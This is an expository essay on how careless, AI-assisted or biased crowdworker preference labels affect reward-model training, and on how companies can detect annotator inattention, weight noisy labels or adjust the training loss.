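In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They flagged participants as likely AI users if the participants admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting suggested it. Of the flagged participants, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others.

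This is a large gap, but passing the check is only weak evidence that a participant did not use AI. Likely AI users made up about 23% of all participants in this comparison, about 18% of those who passed and about 52% of those who failed, so failing raised the likelihood of AI use much more than passing lowered it.

The gap may also have little to do with AI. Of the 46 people flagged, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore almost entirely between the two platforms, and Mechanical Turk had worse data long before chatbots.

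Xu and Malkin gave the question that some participants got wrong to three commercial chatbots, and all three answered correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Preference annotators could do the same if a company asks them to explain their choices. The explanation would then look thoughtful, but the label, which the company trains on, would be a random click.

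### What careful annotators still miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, shows that an attention check may reveal little about harder judgements. In its first experiment, some pairs contained a response to a different prompt, similar to the mismatched honeypots described earlier. Annotators rated that response lower than the other more than 97% of the time, so the researchers reasonably concluded that the vast majority had paid attention.

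A later experiment with a similar set-up tested whether wording affects which errors people notice. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses. Crowdworkers marked the errors in them, and the researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

| Wording of the response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to researchers |
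|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

*Share of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals. Results from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.*

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found about eleven times as many. In cautious responses, the researchers found less than twice as many as the crowdworkers. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex responses, while the crowdworkers found it in 3.2%.

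The researchers' own rates are based on only about 60 responses for each kind of wording, so the differences between rows in the last column may be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, so they were not neutral judges. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer errors or write in a different tone, so the size of the effect could well have changed.

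Noticing one fault also affected how annotators judged other qualities. They marked the mismatched responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression, which then influences how they judge individual errors. If a company asks for separate ratings of accuracy and relevance, both may therefore reflect the same overall impression.

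These errors matter for training because careful annotators make them in the same direction. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Part of this may be justified, since good answers often sound confident. But if annotators overlook errors in confident answers, a model trained on their labels can learn to sound confident. Tests for random clicking won't detect the cause.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of responses. In four of the 20, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of these 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it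 for being specific and accurate.

Wu goes too far in treating this as a threat to the training data, because the swap came after the choice and did not change the recorded label. The participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so they may also have had weak preferences or read quickly. The result is still a problem for companies that audit explanations, because it shows that people can write a sensible defence of a choice they never made.

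### Labels from AI tools

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on where a company recruits. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged nobody when they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, but each group had 50 people, so the drop from 8% could be chance. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of text. All these figures are for writing, whereas choosing between two responses takes one click, so annotators have less reason to ask a chatbot.

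In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed AI-generated answers.

Speed is an unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated answers, 28 named unusually fast work as an indicator. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the likely AI users took a median of 607 seconds to complete the survey, compared with 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that AI users finish early.

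AI agents that complete surveys without a person can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in *Mission Possible*, by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, in which only 17% of agent runs passed a video check that 98% of Prolific respondents passed. If a tenth of a company's annotators were agents, they would still make up about a tenth of those who passed a conventional check that nearly everyone passes, but only about 2% of those who passed a check with the video's pass rates.

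Even the better check shows only that a person is present, because an annotator could pass it and then paste every pair into a chatbot. Passing a conventional check shows even less, because the answer may have come from a model that can read the item.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports on two studies that trace most bad data to poor research methods and fraudulent human participants rather than to AI. Xu and Malkin found no one using an AI agent in mid-2025, though agents have become much easier to get since then.

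Their attempt to prevent AI use also shows why a company should measure the quality of the labels directly. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. This is well below 83.7%, though they had to use a different method to estimate it. But 29.4% now gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion in words, apparently because some people who would have used a chatbot didn't write a real answer themselves.

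### How much careless labels harm the trained model

Random errors and systematic errors affect a reward model differently. Suppose careful annotators prefer one response in a pair 90% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels exactly scores that response 2.2 points higher than the other. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the gap falls to 1.5 points, and if half are, it falls to 0.85. The preference gets weaker but doesn't reverse, so a model with enough data will still rank the two responses correctly.

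Systematic errors can create a preference where none exists. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that annotators share because they work under similar conditions. If such a bias moves the preference probability of an evenly matched pair from 0.50 to 0.53, the reward model scores one response 0.12 points higher. That difference is small for a single pair, but if the bias always favours the same kind of wording, the model can learn to reward that wording everywhere. More labels from the same people will then make the biased estimate more precise without correcting it.

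Reward models do show such tendencies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and identified the training data as a possible source. These percentages alone don't prove an error, since structure often helps the reader. The paper gives stronger evidence of error for vague and jargon-filled responses, where the models' choices differed from people's more than half of the time.

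Liu and colleagues cite experiments on noisy labels, including one by Gao and colleagues (2024). Newer experiments suggest that the harm from noise depends on which labels are wrong.

Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of them, and trained reward models of two sizes. A swap rate of 10% corresponds to 20% coin flips, because half of all coin flips land on the right answer by luck. At a swap rate of 50%, every label is in effect a coin flip. The following results are for the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters:

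| Labels swapped | Test pairs on which the model changed its choice |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, all from the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, all from the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

*Compared with a model trained on the original labels.*

With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points, a drop few companies would investigate. But the same crowdworkers labeled these test pairs, and they had agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time. If many of their test labels are wrong, the true drop was larger. The swaps may also not have caused all of the 11% of changed choices, because two models trained on the same labels can disagree.

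Wu also reports that swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between the chosen and the rejected response, while in the larger model, with two billion parameters, it took 33%. Random labels always shrink these differences, as in the example above, but smaller differences don't necessarily mean worse rankings, because a model whose scores all shrank by half would rank every response as before.

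Swapping the labels on close pairs did almost as much damage as making all the labels random, which is the more worrying result for quality control. If these pairs had been true toss-ups, reversing their labels would have changed very little, so they must have contained real preferences that were hard to see. An annotator who skims gets the obvious pairs right and does badly on the close ones, but test pairs measure performance on the obvious ones. Ordinary skimming should still do less harm than the table suggests, because Wu reversed every label in this group and an annotator who guesses reverses only about half.

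Random labels can also strengthen a systematic bias. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As the real preferences became harder to learn, the model apparently relied more on length.

To see whether this damage affects the responses users receive, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. Choosing from more answers should give a better result, but this gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels and vanished at 50%. Every reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers, so a company that looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. However, the model trained on the original labels judged the picks, so any model that differed from it would have lost points, whether or not its choices were worse.

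*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance of noisy labels in a much larger, eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. With a quarter of the labels random, the model scored 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on RM-Bench, close to its results without added noise. With all labels random, it scored 53.2% and 45.2%. Accuracy fell little on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. The paper also tested a systematic shift in the labels, as if annotators had misused the rating scale, and the scores hardly changed. Such a shift presumably affects the apparent strength of a preference more than which response is preferred, so it is a far milder error than habitually choosing the longer response.

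### Removing labels, buying more or changing the training

If careless annotators choose at random, a company can estimate whether removing labels is worth the money. Random labels shrink the measured preference, and the number of labels needed to detect a preference is inversely proportional to the square of its size. On close pairs, T labels of which C are careful are therefore worth about C²/T careful ones. For example, 100 labels that include 20 random ones are worth about 64 careful labels.

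The next table applies this to the ten-pair test with a pass mark of eight. In the last column, a tenth of the paid items are tests, and the company discards all the work of anyone who fails.

| Careless annotators | Value of 100 paid items without tests | Value with tests and removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, half-careful | 90 | 80 |
| 10%, clicking at random | 81 | 80 |
| 20%, clicking at random | 64 | 70 |
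| 30%, clicking at random | 49 | 61 |

*Value in careful labels, calculated for close pairs and annotators who are otherwise fully careful.*

When one annotator in ten is half-careful, the company does better to spend the money on more labels than on this test. When one in ten clicks at random, the test is still not quite worth its cost. Using it to remove labels is worth the cost only when random clicking is more common than that.

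Removing annotators can waste useful labels even if the test costs nothing. Suppose the company already knows which tenth of its annotators are half-careful. Keeping all 100 labels is worth about as much as having 90 careful ones, and discarding the ten from the half-careful annotators also leaves 90. Weighting each label by its annotator's attentiveness is better than either, worth about 92.5 careful labels. As a rule of thumb, removing a small group helps only if its members judge items carefully less than half as often as everyone else.

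Buying more labels does not correct systematic errors. If a tenth of the annotators always choose the longer response, the longer response in an evenly matched pair has a 0.55 probability of being preferred, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. Screening with the length-balanced test pairs described earlier would remove most of these annotators and cut the difference to about 0.01 points. But if all the annotators share the habit, removing those who fail leaves almost nobody, and the company has to change its instructions or recruit different people.

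The company can also keep the careless labels and change the training loss, the penalty a model receives for poor predictions. One way is to use the coin-flip formula, 1/2 + η(P̂ − 1/2), so that the model predicts this annotator's choice rather than a careful annotator's. Suppose the model is 99% sure that a careful annotator would choose the first response, but this annotator picks the second. The usual penalty is 4.6. If the annotator's attentiveness, η, is 0.8, the adjusted penalty is 2.2, so one careless click affects the model less.

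This method needs an estimate of η, which test pairs or repeats can provide, so these checks can improve training even if the company removes no annotators. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) develops another corrected loss that aims to recover the scores a model would have learned from clean labels.

Corrections of this kind often assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) disputes this, arguing that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. It estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from very little to nearly 50%. The highest estimates probably count many honest differences of taste as errors, as well as careless mistakes, because labels that are 50% wrong are no better than coin flips. A loss based on these estimates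 would discount minority preferences along with careless labels.

Evidence on whether better data helps more than a better loss comes mainly from Liu, Zeng and colleagues. They tried different losses for their earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model, and none of the resulting versions beat the original on average across seven benchmarks. They warn that this may not hold for other models, and not all of these losses were designed to tolerate noise.

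Better data seemed to help more. The team started with 40 million preference pairs and trained new models on the 26 million they kept after curation. One of these models, with eight billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they compared it with had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Their strongest model, also with eight billion parameters, beat the earlier open models on all seven benchmarks. The new models also used different base models and far more data, but the team reports from further experiments that curation contributed as well as scale.

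In their curation, people verified a small set of labels, using search engines and AI assistants where necessary, and language models then used those labels as examples when judging other pairs. At the largest scale, reward models decided which pairs to keep without human help. The result supports investing in a small, carefully verified set of labels. But this curation was very different from removing careless annotators, so the result doesn't show how much a company would gain by discarding the work of people who failed a test.

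A company can find out by adding two versions of its data to the comparison described at the start. One weights labels by attentiveness, and the other keeps all the labels but uses the adjusted loss. Both use labels and test results the company already has, so the only extra expense is training.
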